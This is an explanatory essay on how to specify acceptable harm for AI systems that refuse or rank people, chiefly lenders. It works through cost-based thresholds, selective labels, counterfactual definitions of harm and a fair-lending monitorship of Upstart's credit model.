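# Specifying acceptable harm for AI systems that reject or rank people

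## Intended rejections, tolerated errors and failures

Banks, employers, public agencies and online platforms use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a benefit or an audience. Such a system usually predicts something about a person, such as the chance of default, and turns the prediction into a decision or a place in a ranking. Its alignment target is what its developers build or train it to pursue, together with the limits they place on that pursuit. "Avoid harm" cannot be the whole target, because the operator, meaning the organisation that uses the system, wants it to make some adverse decisions. These are refusals, removals, flags or low ranks that leave a person worse off than a favourable decision would. A lender, for example, uses credit scores partly to decide whom to refuse. Someone therefore has to specify which adverse decisions the system should make and which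 mistakes are acceptable.

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model, trained on earlier customers' repayment records, estimates her chance of default at 15 per cent, and the system rejects her application. The rejection could be a harm the bank meant to impose, an error it had accepted in advance, or a sign that something has gone wrong, and she would receive the same letter in each case.

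Suppose a bank's stated standard is to lend to people who will repay, and it rejects an applicant. If she would have defaulted, this is an intended rejection. If she would have repaid, it is a wrongful rejection, and it counts as a tolerated error only if the target allowed beforehand for errors of that kind and frequency. A loan to someone who then defaults is a missed rejection, and a target can tolerate some of those too. A failure is any decision outside what the target allows. This includes rejecting the applicant because of her ethnicity, even if she would have defaulted.

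There are several ways to end up there.

- The standard itself may be wrong. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, a paper from a team at Facebook, recount a healthcare case in which an algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their need for care. This worked against African-American patients, who tended to incur lower costs than white patients with the same need. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. The team separates faults in a product's goals or policy from faults in implementation, partly so that each complaint reaches someone who can act on it.
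- The reason may be wrong. US lending law forbids treating applicants with identical credit-risk factors differently because they belong to a protected class, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) explains. Stand-ins make this harder to police. The article imagines a lender whose in-house model leans on zip code, a strong proxy for race, and who pleads that the model is cheaper than buying credit reports.
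- There may be too many errors. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, reviewed 774 AI applications, 261 of them cases of harm. They left out deliberate misuse and kept the cases where people used a system as intended and it performed worse than the task required.
- The errors may fall more heavily on one group than the target allows, which can happen even with an accurate score (see "Amsterdam's welfare check").
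- The decision may be arbitrary, for instance if it turned on which of two equally accurate models the bank happened to install.
- The applicant may have no way to correct it, either by getting a mistaken record fixed or by qualifying later. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) deals with later approval. It measures the cheapest set of feasible changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, and argues that a lender can meet the usual fairness criteria while rejected applicants from one group still face more effort than those from another.

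### Four outcomes

Some invented numbers make the measures concrete. A thousand people apply to the bank, and the model sorts them into four bands.

| Estimated default risk | Applicants | Would default | Would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

This model has perfect calibration: of the people it gives a risk of 15 per cent, 15 per cent default, and likewise in the other bands. The base rate, the share of the whole group that does not meet the standard, is 10 per cent. If the bank refuses the two riskiest bands, the thousand applicants divide like this:

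| | Refused | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would default | 80 (intended rejections) | 20 (missed rejections) |
| Would repay | 220 (wrongful rejections) | 680 (correct approvals) |

Precision is the share of the bank's rejections that are correct (80 out of 300, or 27 per cent). The wrongful rejection rate is the share of good borrowers whom the bank rejects (220 out of 900, or 24 per cent). The missed rejection rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves (20 out of 100, or 20 per cent).

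These figures are easy to confuse because the same 220 people appear in two of them. They are 73 per cent of the people refused and 24 per cent of the people who would have repaid. The philosopher Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, traces a good deal of confusion about unfair algorithms to switching denominators in this way. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" add to the confusion because papers differ on which event they call positive. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), the positive event is default, so refusing a good borrower is a false positive. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, treat repayment as the positive event, so the same refusal is a false negative.

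We cannot tell from the table alone whether the 220 wrongful rejections were tolerated errors or failures, because that depends on the target. If the target sets a frequency, the judgment applies to the batch as a whole. For example, if the bank had allowed for 220 wrongful rejections and made 300, it would have failed, even though nobody could identify which 80 exceeded the limit.

### The lender's threshold

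Why would a bank refuse someone who has an 85 per cent chance of repaying? Suppose a default costs it 5,000 dollars and refusing a good borrower forgoes 500 dollars of profit. Write *p* for the applicant's default risk. Approving her has an expected cost of 5,000 × *p*, and refusing her has an expected cost of 500 × (1 − *p*). Refusal is cheaper when

$$5000\,p > 500\,(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{500}{5500} \approx 9.1\%.$$

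That figure is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes from favourable to adverse. If a wrongful rejection causes a loss *W*, a missed rejection causes a loss *M*, and correct decisions cause none, the threshold that minimises the expected loss is *W*/(*W* + *M*). It depends only on the cost ratio, *W*/*M*, which is the number of missed rejections that someone judges to be as bad as one wrongful rejection. Here the cost ratio is one tenth.

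This is a special case of a rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to list the cost of every combination of prediction and truth, then choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. It relies on calibrated scores and assumes that the bank can decide each application separately, which does not hold when the number of places is fixed.

Suppose eleven applicants are exactly at a bank's threshold for approval. One will default and cost the bank 5,000 dollars, and the other ten will repay and earn it 5,000 dollars in total. The bank makes the same profit whether it accepts or refuses all eleven, but if it refuses them, ten of the refusals are wrongful, even though nobody made a modelling mistake. Most wrongful rejections near the threshold follow from the target itself, given what the bank knows about its applicants.

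Suppose better data would let the bank split the 15 per cent band into a hundred people with a 2 per cent risk and a hundred with a 28 per cent risk. The threshold stays at 9.1 per cent and the scores are calibrated before and after, yet wrongful rejections fall from 220 to 122. Long argues more generally that calibration is not enough, since people can still complain that a procedure exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary. A target that tolerates errors "given the information available" therefore needs to specify how much information the operator has to collect.

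### Whose costs count

So far the calculation leaves out the woman's own loss, which is normal in credit scoring. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* follows an established method in which the cost of refusing a good customer is the lender's lost profit, adjusted for what the lender expects to make or lose by lending the money to someone else.

Now suppose that a wrongful refusal costs the applicant 1,500 dollars, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a worse rate. The cost of a wrongful rejection rises from 500 to 2,000 dollars, and the threshold becomes 2,000/7,000, or 28.6 per cent. For the thousand applicants the difference is large:

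| | Refuse above 9.1% | Refuse above 28.6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful rejections | 220 | 50 |
| Missed rejections | 20 | 50 |
| Cost of errors to the bank | $210,000 | $275,000 |
| Cost to wrongly refused applicants | $330,000 | $75,000 |

The bank loses 65,000 dollars by the change and the applicants gain 255,000. The woman with the 15 per cent score now gets her loan. Refusing her under the lower threshold was at worst a tolerated error, but refusing her after adopting the higher one would be a failure. Her score is the same in both cases, and the classification differs only because the two thresholds were calculated using different people's costs.

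The 1,500 dollars is made up, but there is some evidence that refusal harms people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, ran a randomised trial with a Nigerian company that lends through a phone app. The company automatically approved half of the 46,937 participants whatever their credit score, unless the application raised a fraud flag. The researchers surveyed 1,618 people about three months later. Among applicants below the usual threshold, automatic approval raised subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly through lower scores on a depression questionnaire. They found no clear effect on income or spending. The loans were small (first offers ran from about 3 to 35 dollars), and borrowers had yet to repay 46 per cent of the credit when surveyed, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a mortgage, or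 about how people feel after a year of debt.

The Nigerian average covers everyone below the threshold, including people who went on to default, which suggests counting the harm of every rejection. Valdrighi and colleagues keep separate cost tables for the decision-maker and the decision subjects (the people about whom the system decides). One version of the subjects' table assigns a cost to every rejection, and the other only to rejections of people who would have repaid. In the running example, a cost of 1,500 dollars for every rejection raises the threshold from 28.6 to 36.4 per cent (2,000/5,500). Default can also hurt the borrower, and counting that harm lowers the threshold. If only wrongful rejections count but each default also costs the borrower 1,500 dollars, the threshold falls from 28.6 to 23.5 per cent.

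Valdrighi and colleagues weigh the lender's loss against a measure of how rejection burdens fall on two groups, rather than adding the two parties' costs together as the dollar example does. They then examine what happens when the same applicants return after the first round of decisions has changed them. A loan can pay for training that leads to a raise, or it can become a burden. They prove that, when fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, giving it enough weight can also leave the lender better off, provided that a disadvantaged applicant accepted at the lender's break-even point ends up costing the lender less than one it rejected. So a threshold that looks optimal on past data may be too strict even for the lender's own interests. However, if the lender measures its performance by accuracy, its apparent gains can come from borrowers becoming less creditworthy, and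 therefore easier to classify.

### Thresholds as value judgements

The bank can use repayment data to estimate how often people with a given score default, but not to determine how bad a wrongful refusal is. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that statisticians know it as the choice between Type I and Type II errors.

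Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept them, because how much harm an error does depends on what someone does next. The same confidence that a vaccine contains no active polio virus might justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. In lending, this suggests that the data scientist should supply the 15 per cent and the bank's management should supply the threshold. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, then revives his conclusion by strengthening both lines of his reasoning.

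The dispute matters less for a lender than it might seem, because the system acts by refusing people, and Jeffrey also holds that choosing an action takes values as well as probabilities. Long calls the threshold in a prediction tool "value-laden" because it reflects how the decision-maker weighs one error against the other. Long's formula, with the dollar figures above, gives the same 9.1 and 28.6 per cent. But Long treats expected value as only the most austere way to model the choice. Jailing someone before trial may violate a right as well as lower their welfare, and a decision-maker might reasonably give extra weight to people who are already badly off. On this view, 28.6 per cent is not the "correct" threshold either, because it treats a dollar lost by an applicant as equal to a dollar lost by a bank, which many people would reject.

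Operators often make this judgement without noticing. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the software's default threshold as 50 per cent, which treats the two errors as equally bad. The guide's example is a German credit dataset whose cost table makes accepting a bad risk five times as costly as rejecting a good one. By the formula above, that implies refusing anyone whose risk exceeds 16.7 per cent. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, argues that leaving the software's default weights in place is also a normative decision. Russell reviewed validation reports for risk tools used in juvenile justice and found that they concentrate on overall accuracy. One report, from Hennepin County in Minnesota, did not discuss the two kinds of error.

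Researchers have the same habit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), where more than half of the papers used it. Accuracy counts every error the same. In the running example, the bank's cheapest policy makes the right decision for 76 per cent of applicants, and its errors of both kinds cost 210,000 dollars. Approving everybody is right for 90 per cent, but the defaults cost 500,000 dollars.

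When a system's designers never wrote down a cost ratio, Bakalar and colleagues infer it from the threshold. If the people right at the threshold have a 5 per cent default risk, the lender is behaving as though a default were 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the lender estimates that a default costs 5,000 dollars and a wrongful refusal 500, it is refusing too many people. Other operators will want very different ratios. For a hypothetical spam filter, Bakalar and colleagues suppose that wrongly hiding a post is ten times as bad as letting spam through. The filter should then hide a post only when the probability that it is spam is above 91 per cent.

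### Outcomes nobody sees

The tables above count 220 people whom the bank refused but who would have repaid. No real bank has this number, because a lender learns how a loan turns out only by making it. Its accounts show missed rejections as defaults, but they don't show which rejections were wrongful. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

Rejections can leave a lender without repayment outcomes for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications in the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, of which 337,277 were rejected and have no repayment outcome. In *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), a German bank accepted 4,000 of its 9,780 applicants and saw 169 of those 4,000 default, but it did not learn whether the other 5,780 would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist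 but stay hidden from outcomes that come into being only with acceptance. Someone who never got the loan has no repayment record, so "she would have repaid" is a claim about what would have happened if the bank had approved her.

Checking the model on approved customers does not solve this, because they are the people an earlier model rated safest, so the test leaves out the hard cases. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that such tests overestimate a scoring model's performance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that they also misrepresent its fairness.

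Lenders can try to infer the missing outcomes from the accepted applicants, a practice known as reject inference. This may work if the bank decided purely on information it recorded, because a rejected applicant should then behave like an accepted one with the same profile, if there is one. It fails when staff override the score for reasons that are not in the file. Kozodoi and colleagues found that reject inference improved scoring models only modestly. They gained more by correcting the evaluation, using assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, and estimated that a lender using the corrected figures to choose its acceptance rate would increase its profit by about 8 per cent. *The price of a weak shadow variable* reports a less encouraging result for the German records, which do not identify the bias that the correction is meant to remove.

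*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that borrowers who only just got approval default between 1 and 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group. This estimate is useful near the approval threshold, but a lender can infer little from it about people far from the threshold.

A lender can check this directly by approving some applicants without looking at their scores. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used such a sample, in which the default rate was 1.7 times that of customers accepted in the ordinary way. These samples are rare, partly because they are expensive. In the running example, a loan to someone with a 15 per cent risk of default loses the bank 325 dollars on average, so lending to a hundred people like the woman in it to see whether they repay would cost about 32,500 dollars. By the bank's cost table, that money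 is wasted unless the bank's target includes a limit on wrongful rejections and the bank has to show that it is meeting that limit.

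## Measuring the harm of a refusal

The last section assigned a cost of 1,500 dollars to each refusal of a good borrower. How much a refusal harms the applicant depends on what her position is compared with. She is much worse off than if she had received the loan, but she has lost only some time compared with before she applied. A lender might therefore object that the refusal took nothing from her, since she came in without a loan and left without one.

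In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) propose a statistical definition of harm that makes this comparison explicit. They start from what they call the most widely accepted account in philosophy, that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Because "without it" is vague, the analyst must name a default action, such as doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a standard policy. The harm is then how much better off she would have been under the default.

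Write *a* for the action, *ā* for the default, *x* for what the agent knows about the person, *y* for what happened to her and *U* for her utility (how good the result is for her). The harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

To calculate the harm, we list the outcomes *y*\* that the same person might have had under the default, with their probabilities. For each outcome, we count how much better off she would have been, or zero if she would have been worse off, and add up the results, weighted by probability. Swapping the utilities of the actual and default outcomes gives the benefit, *b*. To find the probabilities, we need a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that compute each outcome from its causes and from noise terms standing for everything unmeasured about the person. We keep her noise terms the same, change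 the action to the default and run the equations again.

Averaging over what might happen gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$E[U\mid a]-E[U\mid\bar a]=E[b\mid a]-E[h\mid a],$$

so the expected gain from departing from the default is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more careful, they replace *U* with a harm-penalised utility, *U* − λ*h*, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 1 the agent wants two units of expected benefit for each unit of expected harm.

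### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With no treatment as the default, a thousand patients fare like this:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
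| --- | --- | --- |
| Survive | 800 | 800 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |

The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that considers only survival is indifferent between them, while an agent with any λ above zero chooses treatment 1.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice and can resize it, cancel it or make a trade that adds a guaranteed 10 dollars to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade leaves the market risk unchanged. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone, and it makes the trade once λ is above about 12. Richens and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, using a published dose-response model for the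 drug aripiprazole with a zero dose as the default. They could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the drug's average effect.

Penalising bad outcomes in the ordinary way does not, in general, produce the same behaviour. It has been proved that, for any objective that scores only actual outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, so it does not cover a yes-or-no loan decision.

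### The same applicant with two defaults

Suppose an applicant gains 1 if the bank lends to her and she repays, loses 2 if it lends and she defaults, and gets 0 if it refuses. If her default risk is 0.2, a loan is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her on average, so an agent that maximised her expected utility would lend.

Now let the agent maximise *U* − λ*h*, and try each action as the default:

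| | Refusal is the default | Lending is the default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm of lending | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected harm of refusing | 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Score for lending | 0.4 − 0.4λ | 0.4 |
| Score for refusing | 0 | −0.8λ |

The applicant, her risk and the agent's harm aversion are the same in both columns, but the agent's decision depends on the default. If refusal is the default, refusing her harms no one, and an agent with λ above 1 refuses. If lending is the default, refusing her carries an expected harm of 0.8, and the same agent lends.

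The gap grows as the agent becomes more averse to harm. With refusal as the default, it lends up to a default risk of 1/(3 + 2λ), and with lending as the default, up to (1 + λ)/(3 + λ):

| Harm aversion λ | Highest risk accepted, refusal as default | Highest risk accepted, lending as default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 85% |

So an instruction to "avoid harm more strongly" leaves open whether the bank should lend more or less. In this example, the penalty multiplies the applicant's loss from a bad loan by 1 + λ if the default is refusal, and her gain from a good loan by the same factor if the default is lending. The moral choice here is the default, because it determines whether the penalty favors refusing or lending, while λ only determines how strongly.

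### Harming and failing to benefit

Richens and colleagues explicitly leave the default for the practitioner to supply, and they use it to answer an old objection to comparative accounts of harm. In their example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. He is worse off than if she had given them to him, but it seems wrong to say that she harmed him. They answer that Alice owes Bob nothing, so not giving is the default and her harm is zero. If she were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be handing over the clubs, and keeping them would harm him.

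They treat medical duties the same way. A bystander who leaves a patient untreated does no harm by this measure, because the default for bystanders is not to treat. If a doctor's guidelines require treatment 1, that treatment is the default, and withholding it causes an expected harm of 0.3 on the numbers above.

The answer is coherent, but we must know what Alice or the doctor owes before we can measure any harm. For loans, what the lender owes is itself disputed. An applicant for a commercial loan looks like Bob hoping for a gift, while someone claiming a benefit she is legally entitled to looks like Bob at the shop counter.

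A refusal can also be unacceptable when its harm is zero. Richens and colleagues note that the bystander's inaction may still be reprehensible. With refusal as the default, a bank that rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity does her zero harm, although the previous section counted such a rejection as a failure whether or not she would have repaid. A developer could count the harm by choosing a different default, such as the decision the bank would have made about an otherwise identical applicant from another group, but this works only because the developer has already decided that discrimination is wrong and chosen the default accordingly.

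The more recent *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid naming a default action by comparing actions in pairs. The harm rate of the action that is better on average is the share of people who would have done better under the other action. For our applicant, lending is better on average, and its harm rate is 20 per cent (the people who default). This rate excludes the 80 per cent who would lose by a refusal, because it counts only people who do worse under the action that is better on average.

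### A rival definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of utility. Under its definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome in which her utility is below the default level and lower than it would have been under an alternative action.

In the loan example, if the default level is 0, no refusal harms anyone. At any level above 0, refusing a loan harms an applicant who would have repaid it, and granting one harms an applicant who then fails to repay. This is an advantage over using a single default action, which always makes one of the bank's two options count as harmless. But someone still has to choose the level, which Beckers and colleagues call "more complicated", and that choice again determines whether refusals can be harmful.

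According to Richens and colleagues, one criticism of their formula is that it assigns no harm to a standard treatment that injures a patient, if that treatment is the default. They reply that the default is only a baseline. Any action does zero harm compared with itself, and an analyst who wants to know what the standard treatment does can compare it with no treatment. This works for an analyst, who can make several comparisons, but it is less reassuring for a developer who trains a system on *U* − λ*h*. The developer has to settle on one baseline, and the system will then receive no penalty for choosing the baseline action.

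Richens and colleagues argue in turn that the rival definition counts too much as harm. It classes treatment 1 as harmful because some patients (16 per cent in the example) die under it but would have survived treatment 2, even though treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. The definition can also fail to count real harm. Suppose a thief takes money from Bob and a colleague replaces it. Bob ends up with what he had at the start, so if that is the default level, the definition implies that the theft did not harm him.

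They also complain that the definition is impractical for most machine learning. Beckers and colleagues accept that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general. But they expect the relevant causal models to be small enough to check every possibility, which is probably true for a yes-or-no loan decision.

### Harm that no trial can measure

To calculate harm, we need to know what would have happened to the same person under a different action, and nobody can observe both outcomes. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) stresses that even a perfect randomised trial gives only bounds on the harm. A trial of treatment 2 would show 50 per cent of patients surviving without it and 80 per cent with it. Those figures are consistent with the drug killing nobody who would otherwise have lived, or killing 20 per cent of patients, all of whom would have lived without it. Richens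 and colleagues get 10 per cent by assuming that allergy to the drug is independent of whether a patient would recover without it.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer "interventionist" harm, which compares average utilities and needs no such assumption. By that measure neither treatment is harmful, nor is lending at a 20 per cent risk, since the average applicant gains 0.4. But the measure does not distinguish between the two treatments, which the counterfactual definition was introduced to do.

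*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that when a utility depends on what would have happened under other actions, data can identify its expected value in every population only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome of each possible action. The loan example meets this condition because refusal is worth 0 to everyone, so the harm depends only on whether the applicant would repay. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki add that with two possible actions, any utility of this kind ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary utility. The penalty in the loan example therefore reduces to multiplying one entry in a cost table by 1 + λ.

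A lender in this position can skip the causal model and argue about the costs directly. It still has to estimate the default risk of the people it refuses, which involves all the difficulties of selective labels. The simplification also fails if refusal affects people differently, for example because some find a cheaper loan elsewhere and others go to a loan shark.

Sawant and Stensrud also object that comparing actions by counterfactual harm can produce a circular ranking. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment would. This happens because the comparison counts how many patients are worse off but ignores by how much. The formula of Richens and colleagues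 includes the size of the loss and, with one fixed default, gives each action a single score, so it cannot produce a circular ranking. Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual utilities more generally. They show that preferences based on these utilities satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice when defined over the outcomes of all available actions together, including outcomes that did not occur.

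They also give a case where weighting harm more heavily seems reasonable. A judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail. About 83 per cent of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and 86 per cent under bail. If the two outcomes are independent for each person, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 per cent of people and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge who thinks causing a rearrest is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should release arrestees, even though slightly more of them would be rearrested.

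The recommendation depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. The same percentages would also arise if bail prevented a rearrest for about 2 per cent of people and caused none, in which case the same judge should impose bail. No amount of data on rearrest rates alone would show which assumption is true.

### The lender does not serve the applicant

In most of these examples the agent works for the person it might harm. The utility *U* belongs to a "user", such as a patient or an investor, and the harm penalty makes the agent more careful on the user's behalf. A bank's system, however, works for the bank rather than for the applicants it might reject. Richens and colleagues allow for agents with goals that differ from the user's, and their theorem about objectives that score only actual outcomes covers such agents, but they still judge the agent by the user's utility.

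The obvious repair is to have the system maximise the bank's profit minus λ times the harm to the applicant. In the earlier example, the bank earns 500 dollars on a good loan and loses 5,000 on a default, so at a default risk of 20 per cent, lending loses it 600 dollars on average. If lending is the default action, refusing does the applicant an expected harm of 0.8, and the system will lend only if λ is above 750 dollars per unit of harm. If refusing is the default action, the system refuses whatever the value of λ. λ is now an exchange rate between the bank's money and the applicant's welfare, and the mathematics does not determine its value.

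The repair also loses a guarantee. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action would give the user at least as much expected utility with less expected harm, and they prove that maximising *U* − λ*h* never leads to one when λ is positive. The proof depends on the agent valuing the user's own utility. With lending as the default and harm priced at 500 dollars a unit, the bank's system refuses the applicant, although lending would be better for her on average and would do her no harm. This refusal is strictly harmful by their definition, and it is also what a lender would ordinarily call an intended or tolerated rejection. With this default, a rule against all strictly harmful actions would require the bank to make every loan that was good for the applicant on average, however much the bank lost.

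### What behaviour reveals about an agent's view of harm

An auditor who skips the definitions and only watches what the system does may be unable to tell how much harm the system believes it causes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that acts on an internal causal model and is right about the effects of each decision in its environment. The observer sees those effects but not the model. For utilities of 0 or 1, they show that the observer can put limits on how much harm the agent believes a decision causes, but usually cannot determine the amount.

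For either of the two treatments, survival rates of 50 and 80 per cent put the perceived harm anywhere between 0 and 0.2. (The formula printed in the paper gives 0.3 to 0.5, which excludes the true values of 0 and 0.1. Those are the limits on the share of patients who survive either way, and the range here follows from the paper's own definition of harm.)

Perceived fairness is even harder to assess. Bellot and colleagues ask whether the agent believes that a person would have had the same expected utility if she had belonged to another group. Any observed behaviour is compatible with the agent holding that belief, so an auditor could never establish from behaviour alone that the system "intends" to be unfair in this sense. The auditor also couldn't establish from behaviour alone that the system is close to fair.

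If refusal is worth the same to every applicant, a lender's auditor can calculate perceived harm exactly from the default rate. But the theorem assumes that the observer sees the results of every kind of decision for every kind of applicant, and a bank has no repayment records for people it refused. Even complete records would not reveal the agent's motive. An agent that refuses everyone with more than a 20 per cent risk of defaulting might have a harm aversion of 1, with refusal as its default action, or it might have no harm aversion and believe that an applicant who defaults loses 4 rather than 2.

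## Upstart's loans: how much accuracy to give up for a smaller racial gap

Between 2020 and 2024 the American lending platform Upstart let an independent monitor test its lending model, with access to data and modelling details that outsiders rarely see. Banks and investors fund the loans. Upstart's model predicts each applicant's chance of defaulting and chance of repaying early, which reduces the interest the lender earns. Upstart uses both predictions to forecast how much cash a loan will bring in, then sets an interest rate or refuses the application based on that forecast.

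The model's inputs include where applicants studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor.

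The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes changes Upstart made before any testing began. Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also began comparing minority-serving colleges with each other. If graduates of one such college earn 10 per cent more than the average for minority-serving colleges, the model treats the college as 10 per cent above the average for all colleges.

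### Testing for proxies

US law generally forbids lenders to use race, sex or any close proxy for them in a credit model. The monitor treated a variable as a close proxy if it helps predict default only, or largely, because it correlates with the protected characteristic. Using a close proxy counts as disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of the group they belong to.

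The figures come from the monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). The monitor first tried to predict applicants' sex and age from Upstart's variables. It scored the predictions from 0 to 1 using F1, a standard measure that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. For sex, the variables raised the score from 0.65, the score for random guessing, to 0.75, and the monitor did not consider this a substantial gain. For being 62 or older, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.56, so some variables, including graduation year, clearly carried information about age.

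But a variable can reveal someone's age and still predict default for other reasons. The monitor trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the suspect variables. If these variables helped only by distinguishing older borrowers from younger ones, removing them would make no difference within an age group. Removing them made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one of the groups, so the monitor concluded that they were not merely proxies for age.

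Earlier tests had found no variable likely to be a proxy for race or national origin. However, a machine-learning model can combine several variables that are not proxies on their own into a proxy for race, and the monitor's tests could not detect such combinations.

### The approval gap

A model with no proxies in it can still refuse one group far more often than another. If a lender applies a neutral rule that has this effect without adequate justification, the law calls it disparate impact, and no intention to discriminate is necessary. The monitor followed the usual three-step test:

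1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does both, is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need?

For approvals, the monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. Black applicants were compared with non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor considered a disparity large enough to matter if the ratio was below 90 per cent, a stricter threshold than the 80 per cent rule of thumb in employment law. For example, if Upstart approved 50 per cent of white applicants, the disparity would matter if it approved fewer than 45 per cent of Black applicants.

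The ratio for Black applicants was below the 90 per cent cut-off in early 2021 and still below it a year later. The public report omits the exact figure. Hispanic applicants and women also had lower approval rates in early 2022, but their ratios stayed above the cut-off.

The monitor deliberately did not adjust these ratios for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate measure of creditworthiness may have a less discriminatory substitute. The gap could therefore reflect real differences in default risk, wrongful rejections or both, and a ratio of approval rates cannot separate them ("Amsterdam's welfare check" covers measures that try to). The monitor did not treat the gap as proof of a violation and said that it often finds at least one such gap when it tests credit models. Under its method, the gap only required Upstart to look for a less discriminatory alternative. The monitor assumed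 that Upstart could show a business need, since accurate predictions of default and early repayment would probably qualify.

### Looking for an alternative

The monitor tried many versions of Upstart's model in search of a smaller gap, leaving out different variables and changing the training settings. It would not recommend a version that created a significant new gap for another group or made an existing one significantly worse. It also ruled out versions that became much less accurate for another group, but it never ran this accuracy check on the model it came to favour.

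*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that finding a classifier with a smaller gap at a given level of business utility is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. The paper also shows that the groups' sizes and base rates limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. A better alternative almost always exists in hindsight, for a fixed set of people whose outcomes are known, but it is harder to know how that alternative will perform on new applicants.

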